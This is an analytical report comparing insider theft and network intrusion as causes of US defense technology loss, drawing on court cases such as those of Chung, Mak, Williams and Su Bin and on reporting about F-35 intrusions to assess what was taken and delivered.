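# Insider Theft and Network Intrusion as Causes of Defense Technology Loss

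## What are the two channels, and what counts as defense technology loss?

Foreign governments have obtained US defense technology mainly through people who already had access to it and by breaking into the computer networks that held it. In September 2006 federal agents found more than 300,000 pages of company documents in the home of Dongfan Chung, an engineer who had worked on the space shuttle for Rockwell and Boeing, according to the appeals court opinion in *United States v. Chung* (Graber, 2011). In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that unknown intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter, according to *Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project* (2009).

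Both episodes are usually described as stolen defense technology, but they are quite different events, and the public evidence for them differs too. Agents searched Chung's house and a court tested what they found, whereas the F-35 story came from current and former officials whom the newspaper did not name. Comparing the two channels requires defining first who counts as an insider, and then what has to happen before a technology counts as lost.

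### The test of authorized access

The two channels differ in whether the thief had authorized access to the information. In insider theft, someone who can reach the material as part of the job takes it or passes it on. In a network intrusion, someone without authorized access gets into the computer network from outside, by hacking or with stolen credentials.

The question is not about whether the person had permission to take anything away. Boeing engineers testified at Chung's trial that they could take documents home temporarily but could not keep them. Chung's job gave him access to the papers, and he stole them by keeping them.

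A hacker who logs in with an engineer's stolen password is still an intruder, because the company authorized only the engineer. In practice, the intruder can be hard to tell from an insider, since the activity may look like an employee at work to anyone reading the logs. *Confronting China's Efforts to Steal Defense Information*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes how intruders search a network for the credentials of authorized users and then open the most valuable files without setting off an alarm.

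The federal definition of an insider is narrower. The rule for companies that hold classified information, in eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions* (eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations), defines an insider as a member of a contractor's staff who holds a security clearance and has authorized access to government or company resources. That excludes an engineer without a clearance who works on unclassified drawings, though such a person can also steal something valuable. The federal usage is wider in another respect, since "insider threat" includes harm that an employee does unwittingly and so might cover someone who opens a malicious email attachment. Counting that case as insider theft would be a mistake when comparing the two channels, because the hacker commits the theft through a network intrusion.

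The insider channel includes more than recruitment, although people often use that word for all of it. A foreign intelligence service may recruit a current employee, or an employee may approach the foreign state unasked. A service may also send someone already loyal to it to get a job that gives access to the technology.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research center, examined 83 people who had removed the department's material without authorization and were convicted by the end of 2017. It recorded whether each person began as a recruit or a volunteer and whether a sting operation drew them in; more than one could apply. Citing earlier research, the study also says that people rarely join an organization intending to harm it. If that is right, someone planted in the organization is the rarest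 kind of insider, although a well-prepared plant is also the least likely to appear in a set of convictions.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) gives a rough idea of how common recruitment is. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders in its collection, or 14.0 percent. Some of those outsiders were business competitors, so the collection is not a sample of defense spies, and the share among defense contractors could be quite different. The kinds of insider can also overlap within one career. Chung wrote to a professor in China in 1979, enclosing course materials and saying he wanted to contribute, and by 1985 a Chinese aircraft factory had given him a list of technical questions.

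### Cleared contractors and the data they hold

Private companies design and build most American weapons, so much of the material worth stealing is on their premises and networks. A cleared contractor is a company with a facility clearance, which is government approval to hold classified information up to a stated level. To access that information, an employee also needs a personal clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information.

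These approvals belong to the National Industrial Security Program. The program dates from a 1993 executive order and replaced separate agency schemes, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Secretary of Defense issues the operating manual, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees policy. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does the daily work for the Pentagon and 35 other agencies, covering an estimated 90 to 95 percent of federal classified contracts.

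DCSA decides whether a company is eligible for a clearance and, if so, grants it. The company then sets up a security program and appoints a facility security officer, who supervises the protection of classified information, and a senior official, who runs an insider threat program. The eCFR lists the duties of both posts, which one person may hold. DCSA staff review the company periodically, and it can lose its clearance if they find certain vulnerabilities.

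DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and carried out over 4,600 reviews in fiscal year 2025, or about one review per facility every 2.7 years. The Pentagon's baseline is every 12 or 18 months. The gap is probably less alarming than it looks because some of those facilities keep no classified material on site, but 479 people is a small staff for the whole mission. DCSA also documented 815 security violations that year. Violations include incidents other than theft, such as classified text appearing on an unclassified system.

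The program has a narrow purpose. *National Industrial Security Program*, its ISOO directive, describes that purpose as safeguarding classified information that governments release to contractors and similar bodies. Contractors also hold a lot of other sensitive data, which is labeled according to different principles.

Officials classify information by how much they expect its disclosure to harm national security. They mark it Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Controlled unclassified information is unclassified information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or holds, and whose handling a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows to be controlled. Export controls restrict who may receive information. Export-controlled technical data includes the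 information a person needs to design, produce, operate or repair a weapon, such as blueprints and photographs, and nobody may give it to a foreign person without a license, even inside the United States.

The labels overlap. A landing gear drawing can be both controlled unclassified information and subject to export rules, and a classified radar design is also export-controlled. Data that a company developed for itself, with no government involvement, is not controlled unclassified information. The company may protect it as a trade secret, which is the kind of information prosecutors charged Chung with possessing.

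A good deal of valuable design data is unclassified. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2014* (2013) includes a June 2013 hearing on the F-35 with Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition. Kendall was reasonably confident about the protection of the F-35's classified information, which is the kind of information the industrial security program and its thousands of reviews cover. He was "not at all confident" about the unclassified design information, some of which he said was being stolen at the time. When a senator asked whether this made the aircraft more vulnerable, Kendall said he thought the main damage was that rivals would need less time and money to produce their own designs.

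### Access, copying, delivery and use

Officials and reporters use "loss" for at least four different events, and a theft can stop at any of them. If the target is a drawing of a wing joint, the first event is access, when a thief is able to open the file. The second is exfiltration, when he gets a copy out of the owner's control. The third is delivery, when the copy reaches a foreign government. The fourth is use, when engineers there use the drawing to build something or to work out how to shoot the aircraft down.

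A court case usually proves copying rather than delivery. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person commits a crime by possessing a trade secret he knows to be stolen, if he intends the offense to benefit a foreign government or knows that it will. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the foreign government received anything. In Chung's case, they picked six documents from his 300,000 pages. The appeals court upheld his convictions while acknowledging that no direct evidence established what he did on a trip to China in December 2003, or whether he delivered any of the shuttle specifications he had downloaded.

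The trial judge, Cormac Carney, sounded much surer about delivery. In his opinion, also titled *United States v. Chung*, he found that Chung had sent material by mail and sea freight, through the Chinese consulate, and through Chi Mak, an engineer at a naval contractor. The two opinions conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence of delivery was ample for the 1980s but thin for the years after February 2003, the only ones within the statute of limitations. The appeals judges also asked only whether a rational judge could have convicted on the evidence, which is a lower standard than deciding for themselves what had happened.

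After an intrusion, investigators examine the logs and malicious software on the victim's machines. Their forensic report usually proves that the intruders gained access, and often shows that data left and roughly how much. It may not show what the data was, because intruders commonly encrypt their traffic. According to the Belfer Center paper, security staff cannot read encrypted traffic as it leaves the network.

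Proving delivery requires different evidence in each channel. An insider can keep his copies for years, so proving that he delivered them means tracing the material. Jaros and colleagues use a separate code for people who took material without any apparent attempt to pass it on, and they mention Harold Martin, a government contractor accused of taking 50 terabytes over two decades and keeping it in his home, car and shed. If hackers work for a government, that government has a file more or less as soon as they copy it. Proving delivery after an intrusion therefore depends on attribution, which means establishing which person, group or state was responsible.

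A prosecution occasionally provides evidence of who directed an intrusion and for whom. Su Bin, a Chinese national who told two hackers which files to steal from American networks, pleaded guilty in 2016. He had addressed his reports to a department of the Chinese military's general staff, according to the Belfer Center.

Courts and forensic investigators can establish little about how stolen information was used. The Belfer Center paper claims that China built its J-20 and J-31 fighters with information Su obtained, and it emphasizes their close resemblance to the American F-22 and F-35. This claim needs caution because Su's plea covers only theft and delivery, and two stealth aircraft may look alike partly because their designers were trying to evade the same kind of radar. The paper also reports a belief that China has struggled to combine the stolen information into one aircraft that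 performs like the F-35.

The first F-35 story was weaker evidence than a court record or a forensic report. Gorman, Cole and Dreazen, the Journal's reporters, relied on officials' statements that intruders had copied data on design and electronics systems. Within hours, a Pentagon spokesman told reporters he was "not aware of any specific concerns", but The Christian Science Monitor noted that he declined to address the allegations themselves. *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*, a Scientific American blog post published that day, called the extent of the damage unclear.

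### What to compare

The important measures for comparing the two channels are the number of known cases, the time to detection, the volume taken, how useful the material is to the thief, and the chance that anyone identifies and punishes the thief. All of these measures need careful interpretation.

Counts of insider theft and network intrusion use different units. Jaros and colleagues counted people, and only those with a conviction or a guilty plea. Analysts of intrusions may count break-ins, victims or hacking groups, and the Belfer Center paper describes a single Chinese military unit with more than 140 victims. Both counts miss thefts that nobody found and some that the victim found but kept quiet about. Companies do this because they fear for their reputation and their next contract, and because they doubt that law enforcement can do much. The government may stay silent to protect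 its sources, or let an intrusion continue to learn how the intruder operates.

Time to detection is the time from the first theft or break-in to its discovery. For intrusions, specialists often call it dwell time. The starting point can be a guess. For insiders, Jaros and colleagues had to construct it from events such as the first unauthorized possession of material or the first contact with a recruiter.

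Volume is measured in pages in Chung's case and in terabytes in the F-35 case. It is the easiest figure to quote but perhaps the least informative, because a thief with many files still has to find the ones that matter and understand them. The usefulness of the files depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not fully convey. Investigators trying to identify and punish a suspected insider have a name, an employer and usually an American address to work from, but they may have none of these for a hacker abroad.

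On all of these measures, most of the public evidence concerns China stealing from the United States. This reflects both who steals and whom American investigators have learned to recognize. The Belfer Center paper cites a 2013 Verizon report for the claim that China was responsible for more than 90 percent of known cyber espionage in the United States, a figure that excludes undetected espionage. In Jaros and colleagues' study, however, insiders who passed material to a foreign entity most often passed it to Russia. Those cases date back to the 1980s and involve any kind of Defense Department material, so they do not contradict the view that China is the main thief of weapons designs. They do suggest that a comparison of Chinese insiders with Chinese hackers may not apply to other states.

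US courts publish their opinions and US auditors publish their findings, but Beijing does not disclose what its engineers did with stolen files, which is a large part of why the evidence on use is so poor. American records also miss some of the places where the same technology is held. By 2013 eight other countries were partners in the F-35 program, each with its own courts and secrecy practices, and a theft from a supplier in one of them might never appear in an American case file.

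## What did insiders take from defense contractors?

Two of the best-documented insider cases involve engineers in Southern California who knew each other. Chi Mak worked on electrical systems for Navy ships. Dongfan Chung worked on the space shuttle, and agents found his hoard of Boeing papers in 2006. In 1987 a Chinese aviation official wrote to Chung that he could pass information through Mak. Their trials documented in detail what each man had, but much less about what reached China. Neither case fits the usual picture of espionage, in which a foreign intelligence service spots a useful employee and recruits him.

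### Chi Mak's disk

Mak was a senior engineer at Power Paragon, a contractor in Anaheim that makes electrical systems for Navy combat ships and submarines. He worked on the Quiet Electric Drive, a project to reduce these vessels' noise. Smith (2012) called that noise a submarine's greatest vulnerability in *USA v. Chi Mak*, the appeals court decision that upheld Mak's conviction. Mak held a secret clearance, according to OC Weekly's *The Boring Identity*.

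According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Second Superseding Indictment*, Mak and his wife, Rebecca Chiu, made three disks on October 23, 2005, and gave them to his brother Tai. Two days later, Tai's son Billy encrypted the contents and copied them onto the single disk at the center of the case. On October 28, the family took that disk to Los Angeles International Airport, wrapped in women's clothing in a suitcase. Agents arrested Tai and his wife before they could board their flight. The indictment contains only allegations, but a jury convicted Mak in 2007, and his four relatives then pleaded guilty.

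The disk held some harmless files and three encrypted ones. Prosecutors based the export charges on two documents Mak had written, one about the Quiet Electric Drive and the other about solid-state power switches for ships.

Mak also had lists of what China wanted. The Department of Justice's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008) describes requests for specific defense information, including research on nuclear-powered submarines. The lists included instructions to take part in seminars and put what he learned onto disks. Mak's lawyers replied that scientists commonly receive such inquiries from China, according to The New York Sun's *Engineer Convicted of Spying for China*. The instruction about seminars slightly supports their argument, since seminar speakers often present work they are free to share.

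The jury convicted Mak of conspiracy, two attempted exports, acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to investigators, but not of any completed export. The grand jury had charged him with only one, a proposal for the power system of the DD(X), a planned Navy destroyer, which he had allegedly sent in March 2004. The trial judge dismissed that charge, count four, before the case went to the jury. The Justice Department nevertheless wrote in its headline that Mak was going to prison "for exporting" defense articles.

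Mak may well have made deliveries before the disk. Federal agents testified that he had confessed to sending China sensitive technology for two decades. Mak denied saying so. The agents had not recorded the interview, and his lawyers pointed out that some of the supposed admissions were missing from the agents' notes. Judge Cormac Carney, who tried both Mak and Chung, wrote at Mak's sentencing that the country would "never know the full extent of the damage".

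Accounts of how Mak came to work for China are also allegations. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* traces the link to Hong Kong in the 1970s, where Mak reportedly logged British and American naval vessels for Chinese military intelligence. According to that account, he was already an agent when he moved to the United States and was passing on naval technology by 1983. OC Weekly likewise called him a sleeper spy. If so, he was a planted insider, which is probably the rarest kind.

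The foreign-agent charge covered a period "beginning on a date unknown", so the jury could convict without deciding whether China had sent him or had approached him once he was at Power Paragon. Judge Carney seems to have believed that China sent him, because he wrote that a long sentence would deter China from sending agents to steal military secrets. His remark is evidence of what he concluded from the trial, but the jury made no such finding.

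### Were Mak's papers restricted at all?

Power Paragon had not marked or treated the papers on the disk as classified. Mak's lawyers argued that the papers were public because engineers had presented them at conferences attended by foreigners and anyone could buy some of them online.

Under the export rules, he could not be guilty of trying to send technical data abroad if the information was already public, because the definition of technical data excludes anything in the public domain. The public domain includes published books, patents, and papers that speakers distribute without limit at a conference open to the public. The judge told jurors to accept that the two documents contained information required for defense articles, but left them to decide whether that information was already public. The government had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it was not.

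Prosecutors argued that the most relevant patent did not disclose the information in the Quiet Electric Drive paper. They also had an email from four days before the attempted export in which Mak asked a colleague a question about submarines for the same project. The email mattered because some defense witnesses had testified that the paper had nothing to do with submarines. Smith found ample evidence that Mak had trained extensively in export rules and knew what the documents contained.

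Mak also objected that the State Department certified the papers as technical data only eight to eleven months after his arrest. Smith answered that the rules control categories of information, because nobody could list every document in them. The certification confirmed a restriction that had applied all along.

The family also acted secretively. Mak and his brother each kept a list of code phrases at home, in which "supermarket" stood for "good material". Mak called the code ridiculous and said a niece had devised it for talking about an elderly relative. Robert Burns, an export attorney who consulted for the defense, told The New York Sun that encrypting a public document does not turn it into controlled data. He was right, but encryption and code words are still reasonable evidence of what their users thought they were doing.

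The verdict settled the legal question against Mak, but it is weaker evidence of how much a Chinese naval engineer would have learned from the disk. If some of the contents had indeed been discussed at conferences, an engineer who attended them would have learned less from the disk than the length of Mak's prison sentence suggests.

### Dongfan Chung's library

Chung's papers closely matched his career. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *U.S. v. Chung* (2009), he began as a stress analyst on Boeing's CH-47 helicopter, calculating whether its parts could bear their loads. He then worked on the F-15 fighter at McDonnell Douglas and on the B-52 bomber back at Boeing. He joined Rockwell in 1973 and spent most of the next three decades on the forward fuselage of the space shuttle. In his house, agents found documents on all four aircraft, the Delta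 IV rocket and the X-37 space vehicle. The Jamestown Foundation adds the C-17 transport plane, but the appeals court's inventory does not include it.

Chung had more than 300,000 pages in all, about 250,000 of them in binders in an unfinished storage area beneath the house, according to Graber's appeals opinion. These figures explain why other accounts differ. The Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Convicted of Economic Espionage* (2009) put the total at more than 250,000 pages in the house and the crawl space underneath, while Courthouse News' *Ex-Boeing Engineer Spied for China for 30 Yrs* reported more than 300,000, all in the crawl space.

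Chung got much of the shuttle material from the Shuttle Drawing System, a restricted database of specifications. Engineers could use it only if they had a password and a need to know, and in 2001 Chung signed an agreement acknowledging that its contents were export-controlled. He downloaded more than 500 specifications just before a trip to China in September 2002, the month Boeing laid him off. Boeing brought him back as a contractor in 2003, after the loss of the shuttle Columbia, and he downloaded more that autumn. His secret clearance had ended in 2002, so he made these last downloads as an insider without a clearance, a category the federal definition leaves out.

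### Did Chung volunteer?

The Justice Department's announcement gives the impression that China approached Chung first. It dates the first "tasking" letters from the Chinese aviation industry to 1979 and presents Chung's offer to contribute to China's modernization as a reply.

The appeals record supports a different order of events. In 1979 Chung wrote to a professor at the Harbin Institute of Technology, who thanked him for the materials. There is no sign of any further contact between them. The FBI later found the professor living in the United States as a naturalized citizen, and he did not remember Chung.

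In 1985, Chen Qinan, a manager at a Chinese state aviation trading company, asked Chung for information about the fatigue life of aircraft and helicopters, meaning how long a structure lasts under repeated stress. Chung also volunteered material on the space shuttle, which Chen had not requested, while acknowledging that shuttle information was secret. The surviving letters do not show who first contacted whom that year.

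Chinese officials then became more active. In 1987, Gu Weihao of the aviation ministry, apparently no relation to the Harbin professor, asked Chung for help with an airliner and the shuttle. He offered to pay for Chung's trip to Guangzhou and suggested that an art academy there could invite Chung's wife, so that Chung could travel as her companion. The letters that Graber describes mention no reward beyond travel expenses and a small present. Gu appealed to the honor of serving China, and Chung's own letters suggest that he felt the same way.

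### What Chung delivered

The clearest evidence of a delivery concerns the B-1 bomber. Chung wrote to China about 27 manuals he had sent and attached a list of 24 structural manuals by Rockwell's B-1 division. According to the Department of Justice, Rockwell had barred disclosure of the B-1 manuals to anyone outside the company and selected federal agencies. The appeals judges, otherwise cautious about what the evidence could support, accepted that he had sent B-1 material in 1985 through the education consul in San Francisco. Chung worked on the shuttle, so he had evidently been able to obtain documents well outside his own work.

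He also shared his knowledge directly. He gave presentations to Chinese engineers in the 1980s and lectured on the shuttle in China in 2001. In an undated letter to the chief engineer of an aircraft factory in Nanchang, he enclosed answers to questions left over from his visit. A page count doesn't include these exchanges, though a stress analyst's answer to a specific question may well be more useful to a factory than another binder of documents.

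In explaining Chung's sentence, Graber wrote that he had also given Chinese officials nonpublic information about the X-37, the Delta IV, the F-15 and the Chinook helicopter. She does not specify when or how he delivered documents on any of them in her account of the trial evidence, so her statement is weak support for the claim that China received the whole range of material in his house.

The six documents that prosecutors chose as trade secrets were fairly modest. Two concerned the Delta IV, and four concerned a phased array antenna, which steers its beam electronically. Boeing had hoped to supply the antenna for the shuttle, but NASA never installed it. Two of the antenna documents listed the tasks and hours needed to fit it, and the other two were slide presentations that gave its number of elements. A Boeing engineer testified that the number of elements would show competitors that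 the antenna could work without active cooling, and that the lists would reveal Boeing's costs and methods. Prosecutors presumably chose documents they could prove were secret and commercially valuable, which may not have been the ones China most wanted.

### Peter Williams and Chenguang Gong

Peter Williams sold exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw in software to get into a device. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Williams led Trenchant, the L3Harris division that deals in spyware and tools for breaking into computers, according to The Record's *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker*. An Australian, he worked at Trenchant until August 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

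A former general manager at a US defense contractor stole at least eight exploit components over about three years, which his employer meant to sell only to the US government and select allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Eberly's *Ex-Defense Exec Pleads Guilty to Spilling U.S. Cyber Secrets* reported that he used his access to the company's secure networks and made several contracts with a Russian broker. His motive was apparently money. Militarnyi's *Ex-L3Harris Technologies Executive Convicted in USA Over Sale of Sensitive Cyber Components* put his cryptocurrency payments at up to $4 million, and prosecutors said he spent the proceeds on property and luxury goods. The judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency and a house, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager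 for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The $1.3 million could be lower because the broker paid less than it promised.

Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets and was sentenced to prison in February 2026. He admitted causing his employer an estimated $35 million in losses, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). The evidence of delivery is stronger than for Mak or Chung's later years because Williams admitted the sales, but it shows delivery only to the broker, which publicly advertises the Russian government as one of its customers. The US Treasury has since sanctioned the broker, CyberScoop reported. A seller can find a broker that advertises publicly without being recruited by an intelligence officer, so Williams is hard to classify as a recruit, volunteer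 or plant.

Chenguang Gong's case mainly documents copying. He managed the design and development of readout circuits for infrared sensors at a company that a Department of Justice court filing does not name. These circuits, which must be fast and precise in missile-tracking systems, collect faint electrical signals from an infrared detector and turn them into standard data. Between March 30 and April 25, 2023, Gong moved more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to a flash drive and two external hard drives. He moved more than 1,800 of them to the flash drive after accepting another job.

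Those transfers do not show whom he meant the files for. An engineer about to change jobs might copy them for his next employer, a foreign government or his own reference, and the record on the laptop would look much the same in each case.

### Why the thefts looked like work

All four men had legitimate access to the systems they took material from. Boeing had guards at the door and reserved the right to search employees' bags and cars, but engineers could take papers home temporarily, so a guard who found a binder in Chung's car would have had no obvious reason to suspect theft.

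The insiders also knew the material from their work, so they were well placed to pick out the valuable files. Mak was trying to send papers he had written. Chung's journal records 21 sessions in early 2003 in which he entered and organized shuttle specifications, and he had indexed them on his home computer. He used correction fluid to cover user names, dates and other details on more than a third of the documents he had downloaded in 2002. Williams ran the division whose products he sold, and Gong managed the design of the circuits described in the filing.

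The thefts varied more in size. Williams took about eight components in three years. Chung's library was enormous, but if he had built it evenly between 1973 and 2006, it would have grown by only about 36 pages per working day, which an engineer could plausibly carry home to read. His 2002 downloads were a much larger burst. Gong transferred an average of about 225 files on each of the 16 days, which is not a small number, although a manager backing up a project might move as many.

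## What did hackers take from the F-35 program and aircraft suppliers?

An engineer like Chung knew which binders to take home, but a hacker who breaks into an aircraft company from abroad often doesn't know where the useful files are or what many of them describe. However, he can try many companies, because a modern fighter has many suppliers.

### Many suppliers, many entrances

Lockheed Martin is the F-35's prime contractor, meaning it holds the main contract with the government. It passes parts of the work to other companies, which often pass on parts of theirs. To make a component that fits, a supplier needs some of the design data, such as the space available, the loads the part must bear and the signals it will receive. The prime contractor therefore sends out copies of the data, and the safety of each copy depends on the network of the company that holds it.

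In a declaration attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), retired Lockheed engineer John Korstian described how the company protected F-35 data. Lockheed employees needed credentials to reach the data and permission to enter the buildings that held it. Korstian also cited agreements that limited how partner companies could use and share the information. Such agreements may give Lockheed grounds to sue a careless partner, but they don't fix flaws in the partner's servers.

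A prime contractor with excellent security can still lose its drawings through its suppliers, and the risk adds up quickly when there are many of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a program has 100 suppliers and hackers have a 2 percent chance of breaching each one in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that they breach at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Most suppliers hold only a small part of the design, though, so one breach rarely exposes a whole aircraft.

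One of the hackers in the Su Bin case, described below, reported obtaining a list of the contractors and suppliers for an American drone project and then surveying their networks, according to Carr (2014), in *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC*. The same group obtained material on the F-22 fighter that came from EDO, which developed the aircraft's missile launcher. EDO later became part of ITT, then Exelis, then Harris, so the data passed through several corporate owners.

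A theft is also harder to trace when companies share data. Prosecutors in that case acknowledged that they did not know whose computers some of the stolen files had come from, particularly for projects that several companies had worked on.

### The F-35 intrusions reported in 2009

In April 2009, Gorman and colleagues reported in the Wall Street Journal that, according to unnamed officials, intruders had entered the F-35 program through the networks of two or three contractors and copied several terabytes of data. Investigators could not fully list what was taken because the intruders had encrypted the data on its way out.

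That makes "several terabytes" an uncertain measure of the loss, since the data might be wing drawings or years of email and duplicate backups. The officials also said that the program kept its most sensitive systems on computers with no internet connection, which would have put them out of reach of this kind of attack.

Frank Kendall's 2013 Senate testimony supports the claim that hackers stole unclassified design data, though he did not say how much they took or which companies lost it.

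Edward Snowden, a former contractor, took a large collection of documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. In January 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published one of them, an NSA presentation on Chinese hacking. One slide listed what the hackers had acquired on the F-35, including radar design data (with the numbers and types of modules), detailed engine schematics, methods for cooling gases, and maps of heating on the aft deck.

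Some of these items would interest an air defense engineer. A radar's modules send and receive its signals, so their number helps an outsider estimate its power. Heat maps could help someone designing an infrared missile. The slide is stronger evidence than the 2009 story because an intelligence agency wrote it for its own staff. However, it is only a briefing summary, and the Snowden documents in the press do not include the stolen files, so nobody outside the government can check the slide against them.

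The NSA presentation also gives a much larger figure, 50 terabytes, which some accounts attach to the F-35. That figure appears to cover all Chinese thefts of American military data, so it neither confirms nor really contradicts the Journal's "several terabytes". No public source gives a reliable total for the F-35 alone.

The account of stolen radar and engine data and the officials' assurance that the most sensitive systems were safe can both be true if the program kept classified details on isolated computers and let ordinary design data circulate among suppliers. Kendall made much the same distinction.

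A confidential part of a report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, listed the F-35 among more than two dozen major weapons systems whose designs hackers had compromised. Ellen Nakashima of The Washington Post reported on the list in May 2013. It also included the Patriot and THAAD missile defense systems, the Navy's Aegis system, the F/A-18 fighter, the V-22 Osprey, the Black Hawk helicopter and the Littoral Combat Ship.

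"Compromised" is a broad term here. The list omits the date and size of each theft, and whether the data came from the government, a prime contractor or a supplier. The board did not accuse China; the officials who did spoke to Nakashima anonymously. The Pentagon responded that it was incorrect to suggest that intrusions had eroded American capabilities. The list is good evidence that the F-35 was one of many victims, but it does little to establish how badly any program suffered.

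### How Su Bin chose the files

The evidence is much better for one operation, because the thieves discussed their work by email and the FBI obtained the messages. Su Bin owned Lode-Tech, a Chinese company that sold equipment for aircraft cable harnesses, the bundles of wiring in a plane. Carr points out that Lode-Tech represented an American supplier in Kansas City and shared space with Boeing at an aviation show in Beijing. Su was therefore well informed about the industry for an outsider.

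Su worked with two men in China whom the court papers do not name. After reading the criminal complaint in 2014, Carr thought they were hackers for hire. Two years later, the U.S. Department of Justice called them officers in *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems*, which announced Su's 46-month sentence and quoted a senior official who said they were in the Chinese air force. Su's admission that he had hoped to sell the stolen data gives Carr's description some support.

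According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, Su sent one of the men an email with the subject line "Target" on December 14, 2009. The attachment listed the names and positions of American executives, a website and a telephone number. Three days later, he sent the email addresses of four people connected with a European company. Defense News' *Chinese businessman pleads guilty of spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016) describes a similar list from the complaint, which named four people at a maker of military navigation and guidance systems.

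Names and addresses are useful to hackers because such break-ins usually start with an email to an employee. The email contains a link to malicious code, and if the employee clicks it, the hacker gains a foothold in the company's network. Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) reported that the FBI's affidavit described this general technique.

The hacker was inside Boeing's network by January 2010. On January 21 he sent Su directory listings for the C-17, a military transport plane, and asked him which files mattered and what they were. A directory listing gives the names of files and folders but not their contents. One listing ran to about 321 pages and another to about 1,381.

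Su replied on January 25 with a 1,467-page Word document in which he had highlighted the 146 useful files and folders in yellow. (The sentencing response dates the email a day later, possibly because of the time difference.) At least 19 of the highlighted items had "test" or "testing" in their names, including a compatibility test report and a spreadsheet on load testing.

Su's lawyers claimed that the two officers could have managed without him. Prosecutors answered that his work was essential because the hacker would otherwise have wasted time downloading and examining files nobody needed. Su chose which files to take from a list of file names, while Mak and Chung could use their experience to decide what to take.

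File names are a poor guide to what the files contain. The complaint's examples of what Su wanted included a C-17 brochure and the aircraft's hangar requirements, according to *A former Boeing manager suspected of spying for China*, a Washington Post report carried by The Nation (Thailand). Companies print brochures to give away, so either Su marked files too freely or he wanted background material to help him understand the drawings.

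The hacker then went back for the files Su had chosen. Su translated some of the stolen material from English into Chinese and estimated its value. By early February he had shown some C-17 files to experts in China and reported that nobody in the industry there had seen them before. On February 28 he told the hacker that a document on one military aircraft had "decent" value.

### How the files reached China

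According to Defense News, the group used relay computers in France, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and the United States to keep investigators from tracing the traffic straight to China. The stolen files went to workstations in Hong Kong or Macao, and a courier carried them over the border. According to one email, the intelligence was "always picked up and transferred to China in person".

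A network intrusion therefore ended with a person carrying data across a border, as Mak's relatives had tried to do with their disk. The case still counts as network intrusion rather than insider theft because the courier did not need access to Boeing.

All three men also wrote reports for the people they hoped would use or pay for the material. Some reports went to the Second Department of the Chinese military's General Staff. In November 2011 Su edited three versions of a report on a program that prosecutors called only Project A. He wrote that the documents had "the highest-level classification we have seen" and showed how the American navy, air force and army coordinated their thinking in combat. The last version included a request for support to obtain more.

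Su seems to have had less success selling the data. Defense News reports that he expected "big money" for the C-17 data and complained that a Chinese company had been stingy in paying $5,000. He later told the court that he had made no money from the scheme. Evidently, people who stole data for a military intelligence department could also try to sell it privately.

### 630,000 files or 85,000?

The figure most often quoted from the case is 630,000 stolen files on the C-17, totaling 65 gigabytes. *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, an article by Kidwell, the historian of the Air Force's investigative office, states the number of files as fact. The Daily Beast's *The friendly Chinese businessman who made fools of U.S. defense contractors* says only that the group "would claim" to have stolen that many. The prosecutors' sentencing response cites only 85,000 files that the hacker claimed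 to have stolen, even though the prosecutors had every reason to stress the scale of the theft.

Both numbers probably come from the same document. Softpedia's *Two co-conspirators doing the hacking have not been identified* (2014) quotes a description, apparently from the indictment, of 65 gigabytes "in 630,000 files and 85,000 file folders". If the quotation is accurate, the prosecutors wrote "files" where the hacker had counted folders, and both figures describe the same stolen data, with about seven files in each folder. TechCentral.ie gives the total as 85 gigabytes, which looks like another mix-up with the 85,000 figure.

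This is the most likely explanation, though it depends on a secondhand quotation in a technology news site. It also only reconciles the figures, all of which came from the hacker, who had a motive to exaggerate. The August 2012 email that gave the C-17 total put the cost of the operation at 2.7 million yuan, according to TechCentral.ie. Softpedia adds that the document mentioned the billions spent on developing the aircraft. Someone trying to justify a budget might compare a small expense with a huge saving in this way.

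The FBI could confirm less than that. Agent Noel Neeman wrote that a long C-17 listing in the emails matched the files and folders on Boeing's systems "in extensive detail", according to The Register (2014). The match is good evidence that the hacker got into the systems and saw what they held, but it does not prove that he copied everything on the list. Su's yellow marks suggest that at first the hacker didn't intend to.

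Separate evidence shows that the group copied files. Su admitted that the hacker stole the data Su had identified, and the emails showed the men handling C-17 files as well as lists of them. Prosecutors based their loss estimate of just under $1.9 million on only seven C-17 technical orders, the official manuals for operating and maintaining the aircraft. They called these a tiny fraction of the claimed total. The safest reading is that the group saw a very large collection, certainly copied part of it, and said that it had copied 65 gigabytes.

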